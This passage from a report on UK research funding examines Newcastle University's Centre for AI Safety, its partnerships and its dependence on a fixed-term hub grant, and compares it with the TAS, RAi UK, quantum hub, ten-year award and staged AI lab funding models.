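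There are signs that the joint laboratory exists in some form. Ranjan mentioned an AI Safety Lab to Awdry in February 2026, and this may well be the joint laboratory, though Awdry doesn't connect it with Lenovo. A company can also support a laboratory by lending equipment and engineers, in which case there might be no new building to open.

Lenovo has put better-publicised AI centres elsewhere in Britain. Wilson reports in *Imperial partners with Lenovo on new London AI Technology Centre* that the company chose Imperial College London to host its London centre, whose aims include the use of "safe and sustainable" AI. Imperial is one of the hub's partners, so Newcastle may gain some contact with the work there. Tom Quinn reports for the technology news site DIGIT that Lenovo has also opened an AI laboratory in Edinburgh. These projects do not rule out a smaller one in Newcastle, but they show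 that the university has competition for Lenovo's attention. Including overheads, £200,000 would employ two postdoctoral researchers for about a year.

The Singapore partnership has a clearer public record. The partner, which the centre's page calls "Singapore Design University", is the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The university's iTrust centre specialises in the security of computer-controlled physical systems. SGInnovate's *The National Edge AI Hub x Singapore University of Technology and Design* (2026) advertised a half-day event on 2 March 2026 to launch the partnership, with talks, demonstrations, awards for young researchers and a chance to meet companies, including Lenovo.

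However, that partnership is with the hub and covers cyber security for edge AI. The event notice names Newcastle, Cardiff and Imperial among the universities that could benefit, but doesn't mention the Centre for AI Safety or a research contract. The two sides may have signed contracts without publicising them. On the public evidence, the centre has gained a possible customer through the hub, with no known income from it yet.

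The centre's own activity is more visible in meetings than in research results. Local MP Chi Onwurah (2025) welcomed the launch in *Newcastle University launch their new Centre for AI Safety* and called for AI that people help to build. Newcastle University (2025) reported that academics, policymakers and companies attended, and that the centre would work with the hub on training and policy. An interdisciplinary workshop on AI safety followed in April 2026. That month, the university reported that the hub had led a discussion in Parliament on cyber security.

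Regional development could bring the centre more partners. When the science minister, Patrick Vallance, visited in February 2026, Newcastle University (2026) pointed to its role in the North East AI Growth Zone, which the regional authority expects to attract £30 billion of investment and more than 5,000 jobs. Companies that build data centres or run services there might pay for safety research. However, none of the £30 billion is committed to the centre, and the university already has a National Innovation Centre for Data that helps businesses adopt AI.

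### The faculties' objections

The faculties questioned whether the centre was "no cost", since it would take up the equivalent of 3.15 full-time posts, or more than thirty people if each gave a tenth of their working week.

It was a difficult moment to ask for staff time. The September minutes in Newcastle University's *Senate* (2025) record that the university reached its target of £20 million in salary savings that June, through what it called "workforce resizing". The university was also in dispute with the lecturers' union. They reached an agreement on 26 June, the day after Senate discussed the centre, and the university promised to improve workload planning. It did not expect to return to surplus until 2027-28.

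The centre has "no cost" only in the narrow sense that it could start without a new budget, because the university already employs these people and the hub and outside partners supply the rest. Its full economic cost is not zero, because that includes staff time. At roughly £96,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher with overheads, 3.15 posts would cost about £300,000 a year, and professors cost more. Even if the 3.15 posts include the three-quarters of a post from the hub, the other 2.4 would cost about £230,000, more than the hub's annual support in kind. Most of this would not appear as extra spending, but the same people would have less time for teaching, supervision or other research.

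Another objection was that the centre would overlap with existing ones. The university has publicly answered that, unlike its work on data science and cyber security, the centre deals specifically with automated systems that must operate safely in the real world. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a common definition of AI safety includes security and the hub already works on both. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that technical work in the field has typically tried to make AI systems reliable, secure and obedient to instructions.

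The centre is easier to justify in subjects that the hub covers less fully. A computer scientist can test whether a medical model withstands corrupted data, but the hospital also needs to know whether doctors will notice a warning and who is responsible if they ignore it. Medical researchers, lawyers and social scientists could help answer those questions. For the centre to be more than a new name for existing work, people from the three faculties would have to do projects together that they would not otherwise have done. The April workshop is a small step towards this.

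The faculties also objected that the centre would depend on a single grant. The proposers had lined up Lenovo and the Singapore contracts, and they made grant applications one of the seven work packages. But both outside partners also deal with the hub, so losing it could weaken those relationships. The proposal's strongest answer to this objection is its footnote on how long the hub will last.

### The claim to be first

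The proposers also claimed that theirs would be the first university-based centre of its kind. Taken broadly, this is wrong, because Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy were both operating before Newcastle's centre opened. York's centre also covers vehicles and medical devices, which are central to Newcastle's plans.

Newcastle had contact with an earlier example in Singapore. GovInsider's *Singapore, EU set up framework for collaboration to enhance AI safety* explains that the government there designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, seven months before the proposal went to Senate, Newcastle's base in Singapore, the Newcastle Research and Innovation Institute (2024), held an event at that centre. The centre's director and a Newcastle professor were both on the programme.

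Northumbria University (2025), also in Newcastle, announced a Centre for Responsible AI in May 2025. University of Hull's *Centre for Responsible AI* describes another, which works on safety as well as fairness and is itself a member of the National Edge AI Hub. Neither has "safety" in its title, so Newcastle could narrow the claim to British university centres of that name covering all three faculties, but the claim would then be about the centre's name and membership more than its research.

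The centre calls itself "groundbreaking" on its current page but does not claim to have been the first. It also uses the abbreviation CAIS, which is better known as that of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The non-profit's *Compute Cluster* offers outside researchers free use of 80 A100 processors, powerful chips for running AI models. A researcher who sees "CAIS" in a grant application could easily think of the wrong organisation.

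### Ten years or sixty months

According to the proposal's footnote, UKRI said in correspondence that the hubs would run for ten years. If so, the National Edge AI Hub would continue until early 2034, and a five-year centre that started in 2025 could finish well before then. But under UKRI's published terms, the hub's grant ends after 60 months, in January 2029.

The correspondence is not public, but there may be an innocent explanation: someone at UKRI may have described a ten-year ambition, with a second grant to follow if the hub did well. The quantum technology hubs did receive money beyond their first five years, though only after further bids. The university can reasonably hope for renewal but cannot rely on it as income. Unless UKRI has agreed different terms with Newcastle in writing, it is safer to plan for the published 60 months.

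When the proposal reached Senate, the hub had used 17 of its 60 months. A five-year plan starting in July 2025 runs until the end of June 2030, so its last 17 months fall after the hub's grant ends. At £200,000 a year, the hub could provide about £717,000 of the promised £1 million of in-kind support. The remaining £283,000 has no identified source. That shortfall is an independent calculation from the proposal's figures, not an estimate by the university. If the five years start with the launch in October 2025 instead, the plan outlasts the grant by 20 months and the shortfall is about £333,000.

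On either date, the missing support is worth more than Lenovo's minimum contribution for the whole period. The centre would also lose access to the hub staff and whatever remained of the £2.5 million.

A new grant might not keep the same staff employed. In 2025 Newcastle's Innovation Observatory, which tracks new medical technologies for the National Institute for Health and Care Research, won a £22 million contract for five more years. The new contract required different skills, so the university planned to cut research posts and add technical and engagement staff. A second AI hub could likewise emphasise work with companies over the research that the first hub's staff were hired to do.

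The Centre for AI Safety could survive a gap in funding more easily than an organisation with a large payroll. Most of its members would still have jobs in their departments, and a website and an occasional workshop cost little. But it would probably do much less research across the three faculties, since nobody would be paid to organise it.

The university's executive board asked for a checkpoint after two to two and a half years. Counting from mid-2025, that falls between mid-2027 and the end of the year, when the hub will have 13 to 19 months left. The board will then have time to find other money or plan a smaller centre, but it is unlikely to know whether the hub will continue. If UKRI follows the timetable of the first competition, it will not shortlist new hubs until May 2028.

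## From Trustworthy Autonomous Systems to Responsible AI UK: what follows when a national programme ends

UKRI's £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, which ran from 2020 to 2024, was an earlier national programme of the same kind as the nine AI hubs. There is some evidence of what happened to its research groups when the grants ended. Before TAS closed, its director won a second national programme, Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). RAi UK kept much of the TAS leadership but seems to have done far less for the research groups at other universities.

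### A hub and six nodes

Autonomous systems are machines and software that act with little or no human control, such as self-driving cars and drones. TAS researchers studied how to make them reliable, how to check them and who should answer for them when they go wrong. EPSRC ran the programme with money from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund, which supported research across disciplines and on government priorities. Southampton led the programme's hub with Nottingham and King's College London, and the hub's share of the funding was £12 million, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020).

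Six other universities each led a "node", a research project with its own subject and grant. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists functionality at Bristol, governance and regulation at Edinburgh, resilience at York, trust at Heriot-Watt, verifiability at Leicester and security at Lancaster. Heriot-Watt shared the £3 million trust node with Imperial and Manchester, according to National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*. EPSRC (2021) then offered up to £3 million for as many as four 30-month projects on responsibility. If all six nodes were the size of Heriot-Watt's, the hub, the nodes and the responsibility projects add up to exactly £33 million.

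Because the grants were separate, they ended at different times. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* dates the end of the governance node to 20 April 2024. The responsibility projects had a fixed start date of 1 January 2022 and lasted 30 months, so they ended in June 2024. Lancaster's node had a lead academic until October. In principle, a researcher who lost a job at one node could apply for a few months' work at another.

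The programme held its closing event in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists 26 exhibits, including a robot-assisted system for assessing patients in emergency departments, a method for spotting forest pests and an AI jazz band. The hub's director, Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton, called the event "a window into the early results", which was probably fair even though the programme was ending. The final report from Lancaster's node, published seven months later, still listed several papers as submitted for publication, so the researchers would have to respond to reviewers' comments after the grant had stopped paying them.

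There is little independent evidence of what lasted. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026) covers eight of the fund's programmes in depth, but TAS is not one of them. Most of the evidence below comes from the programme's own researchers, who had good reason to report their successes.

### What continued at Lancaster, Bristol and York

Lancaster ran the security node with Cranfield University. The node's final report, TAS-S (2024), lists 34 people who worked on it over four years: 12 senior academics, 15 postdoctoral researchers, five doctoral students and two project managers. Only nine of the 15 postdoctoral researchers appear on the team list for 2023-24, so the node had lost many of them before its funding ended. Neeraj Suri led the node until March 2024. Corinne May-Chahal, who had led the research on human and social threats, took over for the last seven months.

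Some of the early-career researchers went to IBM Research, the machinery maker Caterpillar and the satellite company In-Space Missions. The node reports that the researchers' next jobs were in six countries, but its summary doesn't separate those who stayed at Lancaster or Cranfield from those who left. A move to industry may benefit the researcher and the safety of autonomous vehicles, but the university loses someone who understands the software.

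The node's research led to further funding, including two Royal Academy of Engineering fellowships on the security of drones and air traffic management, and a role in leading a national hub on future communications. The node also claims the security company Mindgard, which has £3 million of venture capital, as a spin-out. Mindgard's chief executive, Peter Garraghan, is not among the 34 people on the node's team list, so the company probably also drew on other research at Lancaster. Security research at Lancaster continued, partly through Garraghan's work for the National Edge AI Hub, but the node did not continue as an organisation.

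The node's most durable product may be a contribution to ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics in autonomous vehicles published in August 2023. A standards body can update the standard without the original researchers. The node's reports and software demonstrations were still online in 2025, but the demonstrations will gradually become less useful if nobody maintains them.

The TAS Functionality Node at Bristol worked on robots whose abilities change over time. *Thanks and goodbye* describes the node's methods for verifying swarms of robots, design guidelines for soft robots and ideas for regulating machines that learn while in use. The node's members thank their partners and hope others will build on the work, but they name no successor or new grant.

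Swarm research at Bristol did not depend on the node, however. Sabine Hauert, who spoke about trustworthy swarms at the closing event, was leading a team of 20 there in 2024 and had been an investigator on grants worth more than £30 million. A group of that size can lose one grant and carry on. The node had also brought engineers together with lawyers and social scientists, and those links are harder to keep without a budget for joint work.

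York has the closest thing to a direct continuation. Radu Calinescu led the resilience node, and by September 2025 he was leading DOMINOS, a project funded by RAi UK on how AI systems can cope with disruption. The subject is similar, but DOMINOS is one project in a portfolio of 28, and Calinescu had to win new funding for it.

### A second programme before the first had closed

UKRI announced RAi UK, led by Ramchurn, on 14 June 2023 (Times Higher Education, *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project*, 2023), nine months before the closing event for TAS.

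| | TAS | RAi UK |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2020 to 2024 | May 2023 to March 2028 |
| Announced budget | £33 million | £31 million, later £35 million |
| Source of the money | Strategic Priorities Fund | Technology Missions Fund and EPSRC |
| Lead university | Southampton | Southampton |
| Main subject | Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | Responsible use of AI, including generative AI |
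| How most other universities got research money | Grants from EPSRC | Awards from the programme itself |

UKRI's *Funding opportunity*, the call for applications, invited teams from any eligible British research organisation to compete for a single new award, rather than extending the old grant. The deadline was 23 February 2023. The rules favoured people who already had a network. Applicants had to represent a large cross-section of the AI researchers whom UKRI was funding, and UKRI warned that a team without links to its existing programmes was unlikely to win. TAS had given Southampton more than two years of contact with groups across the country. The rules made sense because UKRI wanted somebody to connect its scattered AI projects, but they also made it hard for a newcomer to replace Southampton.

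UKRI suggested dividing the initial budget into three roughly equal parts: one for the leadership team and its own research, one for research by the consortium, and one for competitions open to other researchers. The programme could therefore award about two-thirds of its budget after it started. The large AI hubs can set aside at most £1 million to award later.

UKRI's announcement put the cost of RAi UK at £31 million, while RAi UK (2026) refers to a £35 million investment. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* reports that UKRI committed an additional £4 million in May 2024, which matches the difference.

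The £31 million is probably the full economic cost, of which UKRI pays only part. UKRI's call offered up to £25 million, or 80 per cent of the cost, which implies a total of £31.25 million. University of Cambridge's *EPSRC* (2023), a summary of the call, gives both the £25 million and a total budget of £31.2 million. If the award followed the call, UKRI is paying £28 million to £29 million in all, depending on whether the extra £4 million is also a full cost. This is an inference from the call, and King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* describes the whole £31 million as UKRI's investment.

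The funding call set RAi UK's dates as 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028, a period of 59 months. King's calls it a five-year programme. UKRI's 2024 announcement gives four years, which is roughly the time that was left at that point.

### One end date for many universities

Southampton holds RAi UK's grant from UKRI, and the programme runs its own competitions and passes much of the money on to researchers elsewhere. It moved quickly at first, awarding £1.8 million to seven "impact accelerator" projects within six months of its launch.

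The largest awards, about £3.5 million each, went to three "keystone" projects. Northumbria leads one on how police and courts use AI whose outputs are uncertain. Queen Mary University of London leads another on the weaknesses of large language models in medicine and law. Glasgow's project is developing tools that let people without a technical background audit an AI system for harm. Few people outside the field used large language models when UKRI designed TAS. Because RAi UK could regrant its money, it was able to fund research on them without waiting for a new national programme.

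The disadvantage is that Southampton cannot promise money beyond its own grant. RAi UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023) required projects to start by 1 May 2024 and allowed them up to 47 months, so a project starting on that date could run until 31 March 2028, the day Glasgow's project ends. RAi UK allows no extensions, even unfunded ones, and a project that underspends its annual budget by more than 5 per cent cannot recover the difference.

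Each project is a consortium, so the same end date applies to all its partner universities. A researcher at Glasgow whose contract ends in March 2028 will be looking for work at the same time as colleagues at Northumbria, Queen Mary and Southampton, many of them with similar skills. The TAS nodes, by contrast, closed over several months. Researchers who join a keystone project now can have contracts of at most 16 months.

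The host universities also bear part of the cost. RAi UK pays 80 per cent, so a consortium awarded £3.5 million must find another £875,000. Unlike the calls for the nine AI hubs, the keystone competition required a letter of support from at least the lead university, setting out its contribution to the project. The letter did not have to cover the years after the project ended.

Three enterprise fellowships help academics turn research into companies over 12 to 18 months. Lars Kunze, for example, is developing software that analyses data from "black box" recorders in autonomous systems to predict safety problems and explain accidents. If a fellow finds investors, the work can continue after March 2028 without another research grant, but most AI safety research has no obvious customer.

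RAi UK also awards much smaller grants. In January 2026 it announced 11 collaboration grants worth just under £200,000 in total, or about £18,000 each. One team at Warwick is working with Singapore's AI Safety Institute on national AI governance. Another is evaluating software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. Under RAi UK's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), projects had to finish by 31 March 2026 unless Southampton agreed another date. That was nine weeks after the announcement, though some teams may have started earlier.

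The recipient of an average grant has to add about £4,500 of its own. It must also spend the money first and claim it back with a final report, and Southampton need not reimburse it if EPSRC has not paid Southampton. Such a grant can pay for a workshop or some of an existing researcher's time but not for a new job, so its value depends on whether the partners go on to win a larger grant.

### What passed to the second programme

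RAi UK kept almost all of the TAS leadership. Ramchurn directed TAS and is chief executive of RAi UK, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall is among Southampton's researchers on both. Nottingham and King's remained partners. Tom Rodden of Nottingham co-chairs the new leadership team, according to *Nottingham AI researchers bag slice of £31m UKRI award*. New people have also joined, including Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University, who took charge of the research programme in July 2025.

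The universities that led nodes did less well. None of them leads a keystone project, although Glasgow, which does, was a partner in Edinburgh's governance node. Edinburgh has RAi UK money for a project on AI in secondary schools, but the subject and the lead academic are different. A university can therefore receive money from both programmes even if the second doesn't fund the group that ran its node. The shift in topic between the programmes probably contributed, since researchers who verify robot swarms would struggle to fit a competition about generative AI in courts and hospitals.

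RAi UK kept many of TAS's methods. TAS trained its researchers in "responsible research and innovation", which means considering during a project whom the technology might affect and involving those people in its design. RAi UK made this approach a condition of its keystone grants. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* draws lessons from TAS and the French programme Confiance.ai about putting principles into practice. RAi UK also took over a partnership between the TAS hub and Good Systems, a research programme at the University of Texas at Austin, and in 2024 it supported a residential event on fairness in medical AI.

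Jobs are the hardest part to trace, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many people moved from TAS to RAi UK. Some did. Jennifer Williams of Southampton spoke about regulation at the TAS closing event and was leading an RAi UK project on regulating safety-critical AI by June 2025. Gisela Reyes-Cruz of Nottingham presented TAS research on household carbon budgets and later wrote for RAi UK about AI and colonialism. RAi UK started ten months before the TAS closing event, which would have made such moves easier because staff at the three lead universities could change projects without a break in pay.

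RAi UK reports that several of its early-career researchers have won permanent posts, including lectureships at Southampton and Liverpool. But it supports more than 150 researchers, and by August 2025 it had recorded only seven "next destinations" for people leaving projects. That number should grow, because most projects were still running, but seven is far too few to show what usually happens to staff.

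### Follow-on funding

RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* gives two figures for follow-on funding. Ramchurn's team estimates "at least £3 million" from other research grants and activities. A summary from August 2025 gives £1.9 million, based on Researchfish, the system through which grant holders report their results to UKRI. The lower figure is safer because researchers entered it as part of formal reporting. The higher estimate may include awards they had not yet entered or activities the system does not count, but the report does not break down either figure.

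Follow-on funding is between 7 and 11 per cent of the £28 million to £29 million that UKRI is probably paying. This comparison is somewhat unfair to RAi UK, which was less than halfway through its grant in August 2025. UKRI had planned to pay about £12 million by then, excluding the extra £4 million, and follow-on funding is 16 to 25 per cent of that sum.

Either way, £3 million would keep the programme going for only about seven months at the £5 million a year that UKRI plans to pay from April 2025. Even that assumes the programme could spend the money freely, and most of it is probably tied to named projects.

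The ratio also cannot show whether the first grant caused the second. Established professors win grants regularly and might have won some of the £3 million anyway. The ratio also excludes non-cash support. Shuang Ao, an early-career researcher in the programme, won 50,000 hours of processor time on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer, which could help her research more than a small grant would.

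The ratio depends heavily on what counts as follow-on funding. If Lancaster's security node cost about £3 million, as Heriot-Watt's did, Mindgard's venture capital alone would give it a ratio of 100 per cent. But investors put that money into a company, not into the university's research. A more useful measure for a research centre would be how many of its staff still had a university post a year after the grant ended. Neither programme seems to have published that figure.

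### After March 2028

RAi UK's website lists a national AI research symposium in November 2026, a meeting of all its projects in January 2027 and an awards event in March 2027. The first symposium, in 2025, drew 340 researchers from 59 institutions. RAi UK organised it with two of the AI hubs, including Newcastle's. The hubs' grants last ten months longer than RAi UK's, so they could take over the symposium for at least one more year.

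The programme does not appear to have a public plan for what happens after its grant ends. The outlook in its latest annual report covers only 2026, and includes promises to help the health service adopt AI and to turn more research into companies. UKRI required a review in the second year, but only to settle the work for the rest of the grant. Its call also asked applicants how they would find continued support "throughout the lifetime of the project", but not after the project ends, when they will need it most.

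UKRI opened the competition for TAS's successor more than a year before the TAS closing event, so the successor was in place early. To give RAi UK's staff a similar overlap, UKRI would need applications by about February 2027 and a new programme running by that summer. As of December 2026, UKRI does not seem to have announced a competition.

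## Quantum hubs, ten-year awards and staged AI labs: other timetables for national money

The AI hubs and RAi UK have fixed end dates and no announced successors. Britain's quantum technology researchers have been in the same position twice, as EPSRC has funded their hubs, which develop quantum sensors, secure communications and computers, in five-year rounds since 2014. In 2025 the government encouraged public bodies to make some awards for ten years, and in 2026 UKRI set up two AI labs with 18 months of research money, which must pass a review before they get the rest. None of this money is specifically for AI safety, but UKRI could fund a safety centre in any of these ways.

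### Three rounds of quantum hubs

The hubs belong to the National Quantum Technologies Programme, which Gottlieb and Davis describe as a ten-year, £1 billion programme established in 2014 with partners including the Ministry of Defence. A hub director's grant lasted five years, half the programme's planned length.

| | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hubs | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Public money | About £120 million | £94 million | £106 million |
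| Lead universities | Birmingham, Glasgow, Oxford, York | Birmingham, Glasgow, Oxford, York | Birmingham, Glasgow, Heriot-Watt, Oxford, UCL with Cambridge |

All four hosts kept their hubs in 2019. In the UK government's *Investment in quantum as researchers use sensing to see inside electric car*, ministers presented the £94 million as support for "a further 5 years", and "extended" is a fair description, although the hubs changed somewhat. The York-led hub on secure communications received more than £23 million and enlarged its consortium to ten universities and two national laboratories, according to the University of York's *York to spearhead next phase of UK development of quantum-secure communications* (2019).

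The 2024 round was a recompetition, an open contest that existing hubs could lose. UKRI accepted bids from both new and existing hubs, and this time the set of hubs changed. The 2019 subjects below come from the University of Oxford's *Oxford to lead quantum computing hub*, and the 2024 results from UKRI's *Five hubs launched to ensure the UK benefits from quantum future*.

| Subject in 2019 | Leader in 2019 | What happened in 2024 |
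|---|---|---|
| Computing | Oxford | Oxford still leads it |
| Sensing and timing | Birmingham | Birmingham still leads it and has added imaging |
| Imaging | Glasgow | Birmingham's hub covers it; Glasgow leads a new hub on position, navigation and timing |
| Communications | York | Heriot-Watt leads a hub on quantum networks; York leads none |
| None | None | UCL and Cambridge lead a new hub on biomedical sensing |

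Only Oxford and Birmingham still lead hubs on broadly the same subjects as before. Glasgow kept a hub by changing its subject. The lead in communications research moved from York to Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where Gerald Buller leads the new networks hub. Heriot-Watt had already been a major partner in York's communications hub and Glasgow's imaging hub. Imperial College London, a newcomer, got as far as submitting a full bid, called Engineering Quantum Technologies (EPSRC, 2023), but leads none of the five hubs.

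A national programme can thus survive while a university loses its hub. York could still work with the new hubs as a partner, but it no longer coordinates the research or divides the money as the lead university. The same could happen to an AI hub, even if UKRI funds a second round in the same subject. Newcastle's assumption that its hub would last ten years therefore depends on UKRI holding another contest and on Newcastle winning it.

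### The money behind the 2024 hubs

UKRI's headline figure for the 2024 hubs is £160 million. Of this, £106 million is public money from EPSRC, two other research councils and the National Institute for Health and Care Research. All but EPSRC support only the biomedical hub. The remaining £54 million is the value UKRI puts on partners' cash and in-kind contributions.

UKRI also gives a figure for each hub's "host university and partner support", from £10.8 million for the biomedical hub to £31.7 million for the networks hub. These add up to £114.3 million, more than twice the £54 million. The most likely explanation is that the smaller figure leaves out most of what the universities contribute, though UKRI does not explain the difference. If so, the universities have committed around £60 million. Their standard 20 per cent share of full economic cost would account for less than half of that,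 so they have probably offered a good deal more than the standard share.

Under EPSRC's *Quantum Technology Research Hubs* (2023), each hub could receive £15 million to £19.5 million for up to 60 months. A large AI hub gets at most £9.6 million over the same period. The quantum hubs need expensive laboratories, so their larger awards don't necessarily mean they can employ more people.

### How much notice the quantum hubs had

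York's Quantum Communications Hub (2019) announced its second award on 11 July, about four months before its first phase was due to end in November. Until then, its director and any researchers whose contracts followed the grant would have had little public certainty about further funding.

EPSRC started much earlier for the next round. It began planning in January 2022, nearly three years before the second-phase grants were due to end, partly so that researchers could plan for the following five years. It held workshops with academics that summer and autumn, then opened the competition in January 2023. The timetable in EPSRC (2023) shows what a hub director could expect to know and when:

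| Date | Stage of the competition | Time left on the 2019 grant |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2023 | Universities submit outline bids | 19 months |
| End of June 2023 | EPSRC says who can submit a full bid | 17 months |
| 5 October 2023 | Universities submit full bids | Nearly 14 months |
| January to April 2024 | EPSRC holds interviews and announces decisions to applicants | 7 to 10 months |
| 1 December 2024 | Latest start for the new hubs | None |

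A director whose outline bid failed would have had 17 months to find other money or help staff find jobs. Those who reached the interview had to wait longer for a decision. The government did not announce the winners until July 2024, after a general election, although applicants may have heard privately before then. The latest start date also let a winning university move straight from one grant to the next.

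This was a better process for staff than the one in 2019, even though their hubs were less likely to survive it.

### What a ten-year award promises

Labour promised ten-year research budgets in its 2024 election manifesto. The policy that followed is narrower. The UK government's *Awarding ten-year R&D funding* (2025), published in May 2025, lets departments and public funding bodies choose a few organisations or programmes for long awards. They need no Treasury consent beyond the usual approvals. The government gives four reasons for making such an award:

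- **Infrastructure:** it would help to build, maintain or make better use of a national facility or another core capability.
- **Talent:** it would attract, train or keep skilled people in a field important to economic growth.
- **International collaboration:** it would make possible foreign partnerships that shorter funding prevents.
- **Business partnerships:** it would bring in companies or charities that need a longer commitment.

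An organisation does not have to meet all four, but a funder should look for benefits that a shorter award could not provide. An AI safety centre could make a reasonable case on talent and business partnerships, but would struggle to make one on infrastructure unless it ran something like a national test facility.

Funders can choose a period longer or shorter than ten years. They should also limit how much of their research budget they commit in this way. In the government's example, a department with £100 million for research in a given year and a limit of 10 per cent could have no more than £10 million of these commitments in that year.

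Governments set departmental budgets in spending reviews, which normally cover a few years, so a ten-year award runs well past the current one. For the later years, the funder promises only a minimum, and the recipient can ask for more at each new review. Suppose a centre gets a minimum of £2 million a year from April 2027. If costs rise by 3 per cent a year and the minimum never changes, £2 million in the tenth year will buy only what about £1.5 million buys at the start. Patrick Vallance, then science minister, acknowledged the problem when he described a ten-year budget as "a floor, not a ceiling".

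The funder should review the award during a spending review, at least two years before the award ends, so that funding does not stop suddenly. For the centre in the example, the deadline is the end of March 2035. If a centre has missed its targets, the funder should give it a clear list of improvements and time to make them before extending the award.

Even the minimum has conditions. Funders must be able to end the agreement when the recipient has done nothing wrong, and to take back unspent money. They are also supposed to avoid implying that the full ten years are certain. A director could not honestly promise a new researcher a job until 2037. But UKRI can also end an ordinary five-year grant early, so the termination clause does not make a ten-year award less secure than a five-year one.

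*Ten-year R&D budgets* (Derby, 2025), written for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a charity that lobbies for research funding, was mostly favourable. The campaign had asked for a clear way out when long-term funding isn't working. It also wanted the government to consider how awards would be spread across the country, but this did not become a separate criterion. The infrastructure test does include a question about regional growth, which might help a university like Newcastle if it had a facility to put forward.

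### Who has received one

The clearest recipient is the National Quantum Computing Centre at Harwell, near Oxford, which UKRI's *Ten-year backing for NQCC gives certainty to quantum computing* describes as the first UK institution to get ten-year funding. The centre is run by two parts of UKRI, and its award is a share of a £670 million package for quantum computing. Its building will house 12 quantum computers, so it fits the infrastructure criterion much better than an AI hub, whose assets are mostly people and software.

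As of December 2026, no university AI centre appears to have received a ten-year award under the guidance. The policy was always likely to favour standing organisations. The government says that ten-year money should not replace competitive grants, which are university centres' main source of funding. A funder may also restrict awards to organisations that have existed for a minimum period, such as three years. A three-year rule would have excluded Newcastle's Centre for AI Safety until 2028.

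Individual academics can also get long-term funding. The Royal Society (2025) awarded the first Faraday Discovery Fellowships, which give mid-career researchers up to £8 million of government money over ten years. It chose seven people from more than 600 initial applications. The maximum award is not far below what EPSRC pays for a large AI hub, and it supports one person's research for twice as long. A fellow could use the money to build a stable group, but the group would depend heavily on one academic.

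### Whether longer is better

Supporters of long awards usually cite staffing first. A director with a ten-year award can offer fully funded three-year jobs during the first seven years, compared with only the first two under a five-year grant. Longer awards also mean fewer applications, although Gottlieb and Davis note that the funder gives up some accountability.

The argument about companies is plausible but harder to test. A firm may hesitate to put engineers into a joint laboratory that could close in three years. The UK government's *Government to set new ten-year budgets for R&D funding* cites an estimate that each £1 of public research spending attracts £2 of private investment. That figure is an average across all public research, so it does not show whether ten-year awards attract more private investment than five-year ones.

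Gottlieb and Davis offer the quantum programme as better evidence. By 2023 it had helped give Britain more quantum companies than any country except the United States, and it has trained almost 500 doctoral students. But its hubs had five-year grants throughout, within a ten-year programme that had its own budget and a second round for which hubs could bid. UKRI might get much of the benefit for AI safety by committing to the subject for a decade, without promising ten years of funding to any one centre.

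The main argument against long awards is that they leave less money for anything new. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it wanted to move research money between years and cut back investments that were not delivering (DSIT, 2025). Five months earlier, the government had published its plans for ten-year funding. The two policies can coexist if only a small part of the budget is committed long term, but every long award makes it harder for the department to move or cut spending.

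This objection is unusually strong in AI. A ten-year award made in 2016 would have predated the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its holders could have changed direction if the terms allowed, as the AI hubs can, but they might not have done so, because a group built around one set of methods has few people who know the next.

Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimates that cuts to capital spending, which in the government's accounts includes research, will cost the department now responsible for science about £1 billion by 2030. UKRI gets most of that department's capital budget. Separately, UKRI must concentrate another £1 billion on "big bets" in priority clusters around the country. Coe expects this to come from its budgets for government priorities and for business, which also contain most of its planned AI money. The science minister, Chris McDonald, has praised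 "fewer, longer awards", so the surviving AI centres might get better terms while others get nothing.

### SOFAIR and BOLD

UKRI took a different approach with two labs it announced in June 2026. The Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, led by University College London, will develop open-source models and designs that run on widely available hardware. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, led by Oxford, works on new ways for AI to learn, including in robots and alongside people. Both labs do fundamental research, and neither has safety as its main purpose.

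UKRI had planned to fund one lab with £40 million, but it chose two and raised the total to as much as £60 million over six years. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, gives BOLD's share as £30 million, a quarter less than the amount planned for a single lab.

Each lab gets only about £8 million at first. The figure matches the maximum amounts in the original call:

| First-stage grant | UKRI's maximum contribution | Length |
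|---|---|---|
| Research | £6 million, or 80 per cent of a £7.5 million full economic cost | 18 months |
| Doctoral training | £1.9 million, or all of the cost | 6 years |

The remaining £44 million or so, nearly three-quarters of the total, depends on the stage gate. Under the original timetable, the initial research grants run from 1 May 2026 to 31 October 2027. About six months after starting, each lab applies for a five-year research grant that would begin on 1 May 2027. The two grants would overlap by six months, and a successful lab would have continuous funding until the end of April 2032.

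UKRI scheduled the assessment for autumn 2026, and the call set a target of early February 2027 for the result. As of early December 2026, UKRI does not appear to have announced whether either lab has passed.

The stage gate let UKRI move quickly. The competition took about six weeks from opening to interviews, and the first grants were due to start two weeks later. EPSRC explains in UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* that it could use a simpler application at first and examine partnerships and responsible research in more depth later. The universities still had to write the longer application, and they had to do it while hiring staff and setting up a lab.

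UKRI did not allow formal project partners on the first applications, although applicants could describe existing partnerships. It expects the labs to add partners at the stage gate. BOLD has spent much of its time so far finding partners. A doctoral student, Samson Donick, took a leading part in canvassing companies, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026). By its launch event in September, BOLD's collaborators included the chip companies NVIDIA and AMD.

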